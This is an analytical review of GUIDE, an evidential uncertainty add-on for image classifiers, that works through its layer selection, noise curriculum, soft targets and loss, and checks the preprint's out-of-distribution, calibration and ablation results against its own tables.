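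### Tracing a score back to layers and pixels

GUIDE first has to find out which parts of the base model and of each image matter. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the output with the true class's logit and zeros for the other classes. Each neuron $j$ then passes its relevance $R_j$ back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}+\epsilon}\,R_j$$

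Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to $j$. If a neuron with relevance 3 received contributions of 4 and −1, it passes back 4 and −1, so the total stays at 3. The small constant $\epsilon$ matters when contributions almost cancel. Without it, contributions of 4 and −3.9 would turn a relevance of 1 into 40 and −39. With $\epsilon=0.1$ they become 20 and −19.5, which sum to 0.5, so half of the relevance disappears.

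One backward pass per image gives relevance scores for every layer and for the pixels. To choose layers, GUIDE averages the absolute relevance per neuron over $N$ training images,

$$M_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|R_\ell(x_i)\|_1}{|R_\ell(x_i)|}$$

where the denominator is the number of neurons in layer $\ell$. It sorts the layers by $M_\ell$ and takes the fewest that together hold a share $\eta$ of the sum, normally 0.9. If four layers scored 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, the first two would hold 80% and the first three 95%, so GUIDE would use three.

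Barker and colleagues present this as a way to avoid choosing layers by hand. On LeNet, their MNIST classifier, it selects the two pooling layers they use for Shen and colleagues' method, plus the first convolutional layer. On a ResNet for CIFAR-10, it selects the same three layers as the manual choice. They also prove that the selected layers keep at least a certain share of the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. The proof assumes a linearised model of the network and some further conditions.

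It is less clear that $M_\ell$ measures importance. Relevance propagation keeps the signed total nearly constant from layer to layer, so the score depends on how many neurons share that total and on how much positive and negative relevance cancels. In the example above, the signed total stayed at 3 while the absolute total rose to 5. In the listed LeNet architecture, the first convolutional layer ranks above the second pooling layer, although it has 4,704 outputs and the pooling layer has 400. Its total absolute relevance must therefore be more than 11.7 times as large, which suggests heavy cancellation, so a high score may partly reflect contributions that oppose each other.

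For the pixels, GUIDE adds up the relevance of a pixel's colour channels, takes the absolute value and divides by the largest value in the image:

$$W=\frac{\big|\sum_c R_0[c]\big|}{\max\big|\sum_c R_0[c]\big|}$$

The most influential pixel gets a weight of 1. Because the weights use absolute values, a pixel that counts strongly against the true class also gets a high weight, and corrupting it could make the base model more certain. Opposite contributions from two colour channels can cancel, leaving an influential pixel with a weight near zero.

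GUIDE can't be added to a classifier that its user can only query, because relevance propagation needs the base model's weights and the later steps need labelled training images. Barker and colleagues, however, say that GUIDE uses only the base model's outputs and features.

### Noise that starts with the influential pixels

GUIDE makes several copies of each training image with more and more noise. The target share of corrupted pixels at stage $t$ is

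$$s_t=1-e^{-\gamma t},\qquad t=0,\dots,T$$

On MNIST, $T=5$ and $\gamma=0.25$, so the shares of corrupted pixels are 0%, 22%, 39%, 53%, 63% and 71%. On the colour datasets, $T=10$ and $\gamma=0.05$, so the share rises from 5% in the first noisy copy to 39% in the last.

The exponential formula takes its largest steps at low noise and smaller ones as the noise increases. On MNIST the steps shrink from 22 percentage points, between the clean image and the first noisy copy, to 8. This is the opposite of the effect described in the preprint, which is fine steps at low noise, where small changes can move an image across a class boundary, and coarser steps at high noise. The formula also approaches full corruption only as $t$ grows without limit, so with these settings GUIDE never trains on an image of pure noise.

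The weight map then distributes the noise. If $\bar W$ is the mean weight over the image, a pixel with weight $W$ is corrupted with probability

$$p_t=\begin{cases}\dfrac{s_t}{\bar W}\,W & \text{if } s_t\le\bar W\\[2ex] W+\dfrac{s_t-\bar W}{1-\bar W}\,(1-W) & \text{if } s_t>\bar W\end{cases}$$

When $s_t$ is below the mean weight, each pixel's probability is proportional to its weight. The probability equals the weight when $s_t$ reaches the mean, then rises toward 1 as $s_t$ increases further. In both cases the average probability over the image is exactly $s_t$. The table shows the rule for a mean weight of 0.25.

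| Share of the image to corrupt | Pixel with weight 1 | Pixel with weight 0.2 | Pixel with weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the first row, $s_t/\bar W=0.1/0.25=0.4$, which multiplies each weight. For the third, $(0.625-0.25)/0.75=0.5$, so the pixel with weight 0.2 gets $0.2+0.5\times0.8=0.60$.

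On MNIST the proportional case rarely applies. In the input layer, $a_i$ is the pixel's own brightness, so every black pixel has a relevance of zero. Only about a fifth of the pixels in a typical digit are not black, and most of those have weights below 1, so the mean weight is well below the first noise level of 22%. With a mean weight of 0.08, for example, the first noisy copy corrupts a stroke pixel of weight 0.4 with probability 49% and a background pixel with probability 15%. Stroke pixels are still more likely to be corrupted, but the noise affects the whole image from the first step. The rule gets closer to ordinary random noise as a map concentrates on fewer pixels, because its mean weight falls.

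GUIDE draws one random number $m$ between 0 and 1 for each pixel and uses the same numbers at every stage. A pixel turns black if $m<p_t/2$, turns white if $m>1-p_t/2$, and otherwise keeps its value. For example, a pixel with weight 0.2 from the table and $m=0.15$ keeps its value at $s=0.1$, where $p_t/2$ is 0.04, but turns black at $s=0.625$, where $p_t/2$ is 0.30. It stays black at every later stage because $p_t$ never falls as the noise grows. If each copy used new random numbers, a noisier image could by chance leave more of the digit visible than a milder one, and its less certain label would then be wrong.

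The nominal share of noise overstates the damage to a digit, because turning a black background pixel black or a white stroke pixel white changes nothing. In the noisiest MNIST copy, with the same mean weight of 0.08, a white stroke pixel of weight 0.4 has a 59% chance of staying white and a black background pixel has a 34% chance of turning white, so faint strokes can remain visible against the background.

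### A target from the noise and the base model's answer

Each noisy copy needs a label. GUIDE runs it through the base model, takes the probability $c_t$ of the true class, and computes

$$\tilde s_t=s_t\Big(1-\tfrac12c_t^2\Big),\qquad \tilde y_t=(1-\tilde s_t)\,\text{one-hot}(y)+\tilde s_t\,\frac1K$$

This is the soft-label formula of the previous section with a uniform $q$ and softness $\tilde s_t$. The noise level sets the softness, and the base model's answer can reduce it by up to half. With ten classes, the true class gets a target probability of $1-0.9\,\tilde s_t$.

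Suppose the base model still gives the true class a 90% probability at a noise level of 0.5. The softness is then $0.5\times(1-0.405)\approx0.30$, and the target for the true class is 73%. If the base model gives the true class only 10%, the softness is almost 0.50 and the target is 55%.

| Noise level | Target if $c=0.1$ | Target if $c=0.5$ | Target if $c=0.9$ | Target if $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
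| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.22 | 80% | 83% | 88% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 61% | 73% | 78% |
| 0.71 | 36% | 44% | 62% | 68% |
| 1 | 10% | 21% | 46% | 55% |

The last row never occurs in GUIDE's experiments, but the preprint's description of its right-hand corner does not match the formula. Barker and colleagues write in the appendix that when the base model is still confident on an extremely noisy input, the targets for the wrong classes approach the uniform value $1/K$, which would be 10% each for ten classes. The formula gives each wrong class 5% and the true class 55%. The targets do become uniform at full noise when the base model gives the true class no probability, in the opposite corner. Barker and colleagues describe the effect as a deliberate way to enforce maximum uncertainty under severe corruption, but a confident base model prevents it.

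The settings also limit how uncertain any target can be. The true class always gets at least 36% of the target probability on MNIST, and at least 65% on CIFAR-10, where noise stops at 39%. The preprint's description of near-uniform targets for highly corrupted images therefore doesn't match its experiments. If noise makes images from several classes look alike, the loss is lowest when the output averages their targets, so the meta-model's best prediction can still be flatter than any single target.

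At zero noise, the softness is zero regardless of what the base model predicts, so a badly written digit that the base model gets wrong keeps a one-hot label. GUIDE therefore learns uncertainty only from added noise.

Mixing the two signals helps with one of the cropped trucks from the previous section but not the other. If losing half the picture counts as a noise level of 0.5, the whole truck, which the network calls a truck with 80% confidence, gets a target of 69%, and the ambiguous cab gets 56%. Soft Augmentation gave both 78%. But the empty road, which the network calls a truck with 99% confidence, gets 77%, the highest target of the three. It also had the highest target under SGLR.

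Barker and colleagues say that the targets grow less certain with noise "in expectation". This is true if the base model's average probability for the true class does not rise with noise. It can fail for a particular class, for example if the base model classifies noisy digits as 8. The model's probability for the true class of a real 8 could then rise from 50% at a noise level of 0.5 to 100% at 0.71, and the target would rise from 61% to 68% even though less of the digit is left.

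### The penalty that lowers the evidence

The meta-model has the same basic structure as Shen and colleagues'. Each selected layer feeds a branch of linear layers that ends in $K$ numbers, and a final linear layer combines the branches. GUIDE adds 1 to the exponentials, so no parameter can fall below 1. Writing $\tilde y_k$ for the target of class $k$, the loss for one copy of an image is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k}\tilde y_k\big(\psi(S)-\psi(\alpha_k)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)+\frac{S}{K}\Big(1-\sum_k\tilde y_k p_k\Big)$$

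The first two terms are Shen and colleagues' loss with soft targets. On their own, they would not reduce the meta-model's total evidence for a noisy image. By the same argument as before, their sum is lowest at $\alpha_k=1+\tilde y_k/\lambda$. The targets sum to 1, so the total evidence is again $K+1/\lambda$, whether the target is one-hot or uniform. Soft targets alone lower the confidence by moving evidence from one class to another, so the output for every noisy image represents conflicting evidence.

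The third term, which Barker and colleagues call the self-rejecting evidence penalty, has to do the rest. Substituting $p_k=\alpha_k/S$ turns it into

$$\frac1K\sum_k(1-\tilde y_k)\,\alpha_k$$

The penalty on each class's parameter therefore rises as its target falls. Evidence for the true class of a clean image carries no penalty, while under a uniform target over ten classes, each unit of evidence carries a penalty of 0.09.

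According to the preprint, the penalty suppresses evidence when the prediction disagrees with the target and leaves well-aligned predictions untouched. This is true only for one-hot targets. If the target is uniform and the meta-model outputs ten parameters of 10 each, the prediction matches the target, but the penalty is $10\times(1-0.1)=9$. The penalty is the same if the meta-model puts 91 of the 100 units on one class. Penalizing evidence even when the probabilities are right teaches the meta-model to output low evidence.

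The table shows where the full loss is lowest for single MNIST images, using the preprint's $\lambda$ of 0.1 and ten classes. The smallest possible total evidence is 10.

| Copy of the image | Target for the true class | Total evidence without the penalty | Total evidence with the penalty | Confidence with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 20 | 20 | 55% |
| 22% noise, $c=0.9$ | 88% | 20 | 16.4 | 45% |
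| 71% noise, $c=0.9$ | 62% | 20 | 12.9 | 30% |
| 71% noise, $c=0.1$ | 36% | 20 | 11.1 | 19% |

With the penalty, evidence falls as noise grows, and at the same noise level it falls further when the base model no longer recognises the digit. Confidence ends up well below every target, even for clean images, because a $\lambda$ of 0.1 lowers the evidence for every image. The preprint reports that mean confidence is 82 percentage points lower on clothing photographs than on digits, a larger drop than is possible for a model at this minimum. The trained meta-model may be far from the minimum, the code may weight the terms differently, or the preprint may measure confidence on another scale.

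On the colour datasets, $\lambda$ is 0.001, and the minimum for a clean CIFAR-10 image has a total evidence of 1,010 and a confidence of 99%. With 5% of the pixels corrupted and the base model still at 90%, the target drops only to 97%, but the ideal total evidence falls to 57 and the confidence to 84%. The penalty thus gives the first small amount of noise a far larger effect than the later steps, so the evidence does not decline gradually as the targets do.

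### From mostly clean images to none

The last component decides how often the meta-model sees each noise level. For epoch $e$, counted from 0 to $E-1$, GUIDE computes a difficulty index and samples each level $s$ with probability proportional to a weighted mix:

$$\rho_e=\Big(\frac{e}{E-1}\Big)^2,\qquad \kappa_e(s)\propto(1-\rho_e)(1-s)+\rho_e\,s$$

In the first epoch $\rho_e=0$, so the weight of a level is $1-s$ and clean images have the highest. In the last epoch $\rho_e=1$, the weight is $s$, and clean images have a probability of exactly zero. On MNIST the rule gives these shares:

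| Pixels corrupted | 0% | 22% | 39% | 53% | 63% | 71% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First epoch | 28% | 22% | 17% | 13% | 10% | 8% |
| Last epoch | 0% | 9% | 16% | 21% | 25% | 29% |

The curriculum shifts the proportions of noise levels during training and has no separate lessons like those of Cai and colleagues. Even in the first epoch, more than 70% of the MNIST images have some noise. The order is even weaker on the colour datasets, because all the noise levels are below 40%. At the start, a clean image is sampled with a probability of 11.5% and the noisiest copy with a probability of 7.0%.

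Because of the square in $\rho_e$, the shift toward noisier images comes late. In the 50 epochs of MNIST training, all six noise levels become equally likely only around epoch 36, and the share of clean images drops below 5% only in the last four epochs. Over the whole run, about a fifth of the images are clean.

The final epochs could still lower the meta-model's evidence on normal images. By then almost every example has a lower ideal total than a clean image. In the last epoch, no MNIST example has an ideal total above about 17, compared with 20 for a clean digit. On CIFAR-10, the limit is about 60, compared with 1,010 for a clean image. Clean and noisy images pass through the same linear layers, so an update that reduces evidence for a lightly corrupted ship can also reduce it for an intact one. A system with a rejection threshold might then reject normal images it should have classified.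 The meta-model could still predict the right class for those images, so its accuracy would not reveal the drop in evidence.

Keeping some clean images in every batch might prevent this, as mixed batches stopped the forgetting in Cai and colleagues' curriculum.

GUIDE has some protection. The base model's weights stay fixed, so its features cannot drift, and the features of clean and noisy digits may differ enough for the meta-model to treat them separately. A single epoch without clean images may also change little after 49 with them. On the colour datasets, the mildest copies differ from clean images in only 5% of their pixels, though the penalty trains the meta-model to produce much less evidence for these copies. The preprint varies $T$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$ but keeps this sampling rule fixed. Training a second meta-model with a constant share of clean images and comparing the two models'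 total evidence on clean test images would measure the effect directly.

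## What GUIDE's experiments show on unfamiliar data, 2025–2026

GUIDE learns uncertainty only from noisy copies of familiar images, so its value depends on whether it also expresses uncertainty about images that are unfamiliar but not noisy. Barker and colleagues tested this on six pairs of datasets, training on the first of each pair and treating the second as out-of-distribution (OOD) data. They paired MNIST digits with FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (classical Japanese characters) and EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits); CIFAR-10 with SVHN and CIFAR-100; and Oxford Flowers (102 species) with DeepWeeds (photographs of Australian weeds). They ran every method ten times and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals.

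The base models were small networks trained from scratch: LeNet for the digits, a 20-layer ResNet for the SVHN pair, and a short convolutional network called SE-Net for the other two. The comparison covers the base model alone and four other ways of adding uncertainty to it:

- ABNN, which Franchi and colleagues published in 2024, adds random noise inside the network's normalisation layers and compares the resulting predictions.
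- EDL-Head replaces the last layer with one that outputs evidence, as Sensoy and colleagues proposed.
- Whitebox, from Chen and colleagues in 2019, trains a second model to predict whether the base model is right.
- EMM is Barker and colleagues' name for Shen and colleagues' meta-model, on which GUIDE builds.

The main tests rank images by mutual information. The base model gives a single softmax output with no spread of predictions, so its mutual information is zero for every image and its AUROC should be 50%. But its reported AUROC on FashionMNIST is 84%, so Barker and colleagues must have used some other score there, though they do not say which.

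Measuring coverage also requires a rejection threshold. GUIDE sets it using validation images from both datasets in a pair, choosing the value that gives the largest gap between the share of normal images accepted and the share of unfamiliar ones accepted. A deployed system would rarely have samples of the unfamiliar data in advance. The threshold also changes with the pair, so GUIDE accepts 87% of normal digits when the other dataset is clothing, 90% when it is Japanese characters and 85% when it is EMNIST. It therefore rejects 10% to 15% of normal digits, which creates a lot of work for whoever handles the rejections, whereas CCAT limits rejections to 1% of correctly classified clean images. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is the safer figure to compare.

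### The 77% and 80% in the abstract

According to the preprint's abstract, GUIDE improves OOD detection by about 77% and adversarial attack detection by about 80%. Barker and colleagues repeat both numbers in the abstract of their 2026 conference version, but neither abstract defines them. Neither number is an AUROC, and GUIDE did not raise AUROC by 77%.

They do fit GUIDE's relative reduction in coverage compared with EMM on one pair of datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST. EMM accepts 31.87% of the clothing images and GUIDE accepts 7.34%, a 77% reduction. For attacked digits, the figures are 22.18% and 4.60%, a 79% reduction. The lead author has also reported results this way in another paper. *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Barker et al., 2026) reports that a different evidential method reduces coverage by up to about 55% on OOD data and 90%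 on adversarial data.

If that reading is right, the 77% is the best of six results. The same calculation gives cuts of 63% on KMNIST, 56% on EMNIST and 11% on CIFAR-100. On the other two pairs, GUIDE accepts more unfamiliar images than EMM, with 19% versus 16% on SVHN and 20% versus 11% on DeepWeeds.

### Strong on digits, mixed on photographs

The table gives the AUROC in percent for separating normal from unfamiliar images, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

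| Pair | Base model | ABNN | Whitebox | EMM | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 84.2 (80.2–88.2) | 85.9 (84.5–87.4) | 88.4 (86.2–90.5) | 77.7 (63.7–91.7) | 94.9 (93.4–96.3) |
| MNIST, KMNIST | 88.3 (87.6–88.9) | 86.8 (85.9–87.7) | 94.6 (93.9–95.4) | 89.7 (86.3–93.0) | 96.7 (96.2–97.2) |
| MNIST, EMNIST | 85.5 (84.8–86.1) | 83.6 (82.9–84.3) | 89.5 (88.7–90.2) | 77.4 (72.9–81.9) | 91.1 (89.9–92.3) |
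| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 82.0 (78.5–85.4) | 79.6 (77.4–81.8) | 82.0 (77.8–86.1) | 78.8 (62.5–95.1) | 89.4 (83.0–95.8) |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 70.4 (69.5–71.3) | 71.8 (71.4–72.2) | 70.1 (67.1–73.1) | 71.8 (69.6–74.0) | 71.6 (70.5–72.7) |
| Flowers, DeepWeeds | 66.8 (56.6–76.9) | 82.4 (72.1–92.7) | 53.9 (30.5–77.3) | 69.6 (58.5–80.8) | 81.6 (71.3–92.0) |

GUIDE's clearest win is on FashionMNIST, where it beats the next method by more than six points and the intervals are far from overlapping. This is evidence of transfer, because the meta-model never trained on images of clothing, which don't look like digits covered in black and white specks.

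The EMNIST result is harder to interpret because 10 of EMNIST's 47 classes are digits. If the classes are equally common, digits make up 21% of its images. A method that could not tell these digits from MNIST's would score 50% on them, so even with perfect scores on all the letters, its AUROC would be only 89.4%. GUIDE's 91.1% is above that limit, so it must partly distinguish EMNIST's digits from MNIST's. This raises its AUROC, even though a user of a digit classifier would want both sets of digits accepted.

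On SVHN, GUIDE leads the base model by 7.4 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about as large because the runs vary so much. On CIFAR-100, the hardest pair, GUIDE is one point above the base model and level with ABNN and EMM. Barker and colleagues call CIFAR-100 "near-OOD" because its classes partly overlap with CIFAR-10's (it has pickup trucks, for instance), and noisy training images seem to teach a model little about objects that closely resemble those it was trained on. On DeepWeeds, ABNN is slightly ahead of GUIDE, but both methods have intervals more than 20 points wide.

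The preprint's summary overstates these results. Barker and colleagues write that GUIDE has the highest AUROC on pairs including CIFAR-100 and DeepWeeds, but their table contradicts this. They also write that it consistently keeps OOD coverage below 10%, but it does so on only two of the six pairs.

On FashionMNIST, GUIDE's AUROC was 96.6% using one minus its confidence as the uncertainty score and 96.9% using differential entropy, which measures how spread out the whole Dirichlet distribution is. Mutual information, the score in the main table, was the weakest of the three. This is slightly awkward for the evidential approach, because plain confidence can't tell missing evidence from conflicting evidence, yet it ranked the clothing images about as well. The Dirichlet output may still help by shaping the training. Li et al. (2026), in *Stop Guessing*, argue that the uncertainty score should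 match the training objective and propose one based on the gap between the evidence for the target class and the evidence for the rest.

### Baselines that did better in their own paper

EMM's 77.7% on FashionMNIST is surprising, because Shen and colleagues reported 99.6% for the same method on the same two datasets, also with a LeNet. The other methods that appear in both studies fell as well:

| Pair and method | Shen and colleagues' run | Barker and colleagues' run |
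|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, base model | 97.8 | 84.2 |
| FashionMNIST, Whitebox | 97.7 | 88.4 |
| FashionMNIST, EMM | 99.6 | 77.7 |
| KMNIST, EMM | 97.7 | 89.7 |
| SVHN, Whitebox | 96.9 | 82.0 |
| SVHN, EMM | 100.0 | 78.8 |

GUIDE's best FashionMNIST figure in any test, 96.9%, is lower than what Shen and colleagues got from a plain LeNet.

Some of the gap on SVHN could come from the base model, which was a VGG-16 in the earlier study and a small ResNet in the later one. On the digits, both studies used a LeNet, so training is the more likely cause. Barker and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.01 with the Adam optimiser, ten times its usual default, which might have produced a base model with less useful features. They also don't say whether they kept Shen and colleagues' stopping rule based on noisy validation images. EMM's interval on FashionMNIST spans 28 points over ten runs, while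 Shen and colleagues' five runs gave a spread of 0.2 points either way, which suggests that something in the later set-up was unstable.

Barker and colleagues attached GUIDE to the same base models that its rivals use, so it did improve those networks. The comparison does not establish whether GUIDE would improve a base model that already scores 97.8%, or whether it beats a well-tuned EMM. It also leaves out LULA, an add-on method that scored 99.4% on FashionMNIST in Shen and colleagues' tests, although LULA needs some OOD data for training.

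### Accuracy on the images a model accepts

In Barker and colleagues' table, GUIDE's accuracy on normal data is 99.9% for digits, but for photographs it is lower than the base model's: 88.5% against 93.3% on the SVHN pair, 88.9% against 92.3% on the CIFAR-100 pair and 90.8% against 99.1% on Flowers. The digit result supports their statement that none of the methods compromises accuracy on normal data, but the photograph results contradict it.

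These may be accuracies on accepted images only. On MNIST, EDL-Head's listed accuracy is 99.4% when mutual information decides the rejections and 96.9% when differential entropy does, although the rejection score has no influence on which class a model predicts. (Separate training runs could also explain the change.) If so, a method that accepts more images will tend to look less accurate, because it answers harder ones. Multiplying coverage by accuracy gives a rough picture of what happens to 100 normal images:

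| Pair | Method | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Base model | 60 | 4 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | GUIDE | 71 | 9 | 19 |
| Flowers, DeepWeeds | Base model | 45 | 0.4 | 55 |
| Flowers, DeepWeeds | ABNN | 73 | 0.8 | 26 |
| Flowers, DeepWeeds | GUIDE | 68 | 7 | 25 |

On the SVHN pair, GUIDE answers 11 more images per 100 correctly and 5 more wrongly. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Barker and colleagues count only the 16-point rise in coverage, which includes both the correct and the wrong answers.

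On Flowers, greater coverage can't explain GUIDE's additional mistakes, because ABNN accepts almost the same share of images and makes about an eighth as many. The flower data are scarce, with roughly 48 original photographs per species in the training set, and GUIDE's meta-model has to learn to distinguish 102 species using features of increasingly noisy pictures. Because GUIDE leaves the base model intact, a simple fix might be to take the class from the base model and use GUIDE only to decide which images to reject. Barker and colleagues do not report that combination.

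### Calibration figures that do not fit together

Barker and colleagues report a smoothed expected calibration error on MNIST of 0.317 for the base model, 0.265 for EDL-Head, 0.193 for EMM and 0.061 for GUIDE. They describe the base model and EDL-Head as overconfident and EMM as underconfident. They do not define the measure.

By the usual definition, an overconfidence error of 0.317 means that confidence exceeds accuracy by about 32 points on average. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so accuracy could be at most 68%, but the listed accuracy is 99.8%. Even if that figure covers only the accepted images, and the base model misclassified all of the 21% of digits it rejected, its accuracy over all digits would still be 79%, which is above 68%.

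The base model's reported log loss puts a tighter limit on its overconfidence. Log loss is the average cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, and here it is 0.09. A misclassified digit has $p_y$ of at most 50%, so its loss is at least 0.69. At most 0.09/0.69, or 13%, of the digits can be misclassified, so the overconfidence can't exceed 13 points. The 0.317 must measure something else, or come from a different model or set of images.

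GUIDE also reports two figures that are hard to reconcile. Its log loss on clean MNIST digits is 1.13, which corresponds to a typical true-class probability of $e^{-1.13}\approx0.32$. But the reported 82-point drop in confidence between digits and clothing requires an average confidence of at least 92% on digits, because confidence over ten classes is never below 10%. Both figures could be true only if the meta-model misclassified many digits with near-total confidence, and its other results show no sign of that. A calibration error of 0.061 is consistent with the 92% but not with the 32%.

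Barker and colleagues also treat a higher log loss as better because they take it to show less overconfidence. Normally a lower loss is better, because a higher loss on clean test images with known labels means that the model gave the right answers less probability. By that standard, GUIDE is much worse than the base model on MNIST (1.13 against 0.09) and on Flowers (3.29 against 1.31), where its typical true-class probability is under 4%. It is better than the base model on CIFAR-10, at 1.17 against 1.83 for the ResNet and 1.34 against 2.41 for the SE-Net. Spreading probability evenly over the ten classes would give 2.30, so the base SE-Net does slightly worse than that, presumably because its mistakes are very confident.

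I would not lean on any of the calibration results until someone has recomputed them from the code.

### Noisy images without uncertain labels

Barker and colleagues also tested two partial versions of GUIDE. One is EMM using the layers that GUIDE selects. The other is EMM trained on GUIDE's noisy copies in GUIDE's order, but with one-hot labels and the older loss. The table gives AUROC in percent.

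| OOD dataset | EMM | EMM with GUIDE's layers | EMM with noisy copies | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 77.7 | 74.5 | 72.9 | 94.9 |
| KMNIST | 89.7 | 94.0 | 82.6 | 96.7 |
| EMNIST | 77.4 | 84.7 | 75.1 | 91.1 |
| SVHN | 78.8 | 74.9 | 56.0 | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 55.6 | 71.6 |
| DeepWeeds | 69.6 | 78.7 | 66.0 | 81.6 |

Adding the noisy copies lowered the average AUROC on all six pairs. Some of the drops, including the one on FashionMNIST, are within the variation between runs, but those on KMNIST and CIFAR-100 are larger. Training on damaged pictures with one-hot labels makes the model confident on them, and seems to make it more confident on unfamiliar pictures too.

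The SVHN pair shows most clearly what the uncertain labels and the new loss contribute. GUIDE and EMM use the same three ResNet layers there, so the last two columns differ in little besides the targets and the loss, and AUROC rises from 56% to 89% between them. The shared layers also mean that the first two columns should describe the same method, yet they differ by four points in AUROC and 16 in listed accuracy, which shows how noisy the results are.

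On CIFAR-100, the noisy copies cost EMM 16 points, and GUIDE's targets and loss only bring it back to where it started.

Barker and colleagues conclude that all of GUIDE's components are essential, but their experiments can't support this because none removes a single component from the full method. No run keeps the soft targets but drops the evidence penalty, and none uses randomly chosen pixels instead of the most influential ones. Showing the noise levels in shuffled order or in equal proportions throughout would test the curriculum itself, but no run does this.

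The settings that the experiments did vary offer some indirect evidence. The AUROC on FashionMNIST was 94.5% with only two noisy copies of each digit instead of five, at 22% and 39% noise, and also 94.5% with twenty copies, reaching 99% noise. A steeper schedule that begins at 63% noise, with no mild copies, gave 94.3%. Three runs that happened to select identical layers gave 93.9%, 94.4% and 95.3%, so differences of about a point are not meaningful. Apart from one unexplained dip to 91.5% at an intermediate steepness, the results suggest that GUIDE needs some noisy images with uncertain labels, but that how finely the noise is graded matters little. CCAT's results suggested the same.

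The number of layers mattered just as little on this pair. Reading one pooling layer gave 94.8% and reading four layers gave 95.1%.

### Evidence on ordering from another field

The missing control has been run for a different task. In *Supervision-Adaptive Curriculum and Guarded Anti-Curriculum Learning for Dense Prediction*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that label every pixel of an image, for example to outline a camouflaged animal. With the same training budget, showing easy images before hard ones did no better than a random order. They suggest that in easy images the object's texture often distinguishes it from the background, so a network that sees these images first learns to rely on texture. Consistent with this, the easy-first networks were more sensitive to changes in fine detail.

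Their own method, PaceShift, still uses an order, but a coarse one with two phases. It first trains the network on images whose labels seem reliable. It estimates reliability from how well the network's prediction agrees with the label, how stable the prediction is when the image changes slightly, how much different models disagree, and how certain the prediction is. In the second phase, PaceShift filters fine detail out of the images, so the network has to learn without it. The order matters because starting the filtering right after a short warm-up gave worse results than ordinary training on every measure reported. He and colleagues report better calibration and more robustness to corruption with PaceShift in the settings they examined.

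GUIDE's order is broadly similar to PaceShift's, but the network in PaceShift is still learning its features, so early training can harm what it learns later. GUIDE's base model is frozen and only a few linear layers learn, so the order probably matters less. The random-order result is a good reason to run the same control on GUIDE, but it is weak evidence of what that control would show.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

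Barker and colleagues list "theoretical guarantees for GUIDE's soundness and convergence" among their contributions. The one theorem they prove concerns the choice of layers. It says that the meta-model receives at least a share

$$\rho\,\kappa\,\eta$$

of the Fisher information available in the base model's correlated layers. Here $\eta$ is the threshold from GUIDE's layer selection, normally 0.9. The factor $\kappa$ describes how well relevance scores match Fisher information, and $\rho$ is the share that survives when each layer's features shrink to one number per class.

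The proof treats the base model's logits as a sum of linear functions of its layers' features. Starting from the layer nearest the output, it removes from each layer's features the part that can be predicted linearly from the layers already processed. The remainders are uncorrelated, so their contributions to the Fisher information add, and each contribution is proportional to the variance of that layer's remainder. Choosing layers that hold a share $\kappa\eta$ of the total and keeping a share $\rho$ of each gives the bound.

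The strength of the guarantee depends mostly on $\kappa$ and $\rho$. The proof assumes that layers with high relevance also hold a corresponding share of the information, and $\kappa$ accounts for any mismatch. If $\kappa$ and $\rho$ were both 0.5, the guaranteed share would be 22.5%, not 90%. Barker and colleagues argue that both are close to 1 under good conditions. This is a strong requirement for $\rho$, because the proof projects the 4,704 outputs of LeNet's first convolutional layer onto ten dimensions, which would have to contain almost all the variance. Barker and colleagues checked the layer selection on LeNet and found that the chosen layers held slightly more Fisher information than the target, which supports a $\kappa$ near 1 for that network.

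The theorem does not show that the meta-model's uncertainty is right, even when both factors are 1, because it does not involve the noise, the soft targets or the loss. EMM with GUIDE's layers meets the same conditions for the choice of layers, and its AUROC on FashionMNIST is 74.5%. A model can receive all the information it needs and still be overconfident. The preprint also contains no proof of convergence, only the much weaker statement that the loss is smooth enough for gradient-based training.

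### Does low evidence mean missing knowledge?

A broader objection to evidential learning in general is that uncertainty due to missing knowledge should shrink as a model sees more data, but evidential uncertainty need not. The objection comes partly from *Are uncertainty quantification capabilities of evidential deep learning a mirage?*, a 2024 paper that all six people who built EMM helped write. *Evidential Transformation Network* cites that paper, but the preprint on GUIDE does not.

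This follows from the loss, in which the ideal total evidence for a clean training image is $K+1/\lambda$. That total depends on the choice of $\lambda$ but not on the number of training images. With GUIDE's MNIST setting of $\lambda=0.1$, the ideal uncertainty is 50%, whether the training set has 600 digits or 60,000. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.001 lowers it to 1%.

GUIDE's penalty makes the ideal evidence vary from image to image, but still not with the amount of training data. Its uncertainty is better understood as a learned score for how much an image resembles the damaged training copies. Such a score can be very good at distinguishing clothing from digits, and interpreting it this way doesn't change the AUROCs. The distinction matters when someone reads the score as a measure of how much the model has left to learn, for instance to decide whether collecting more data would help.

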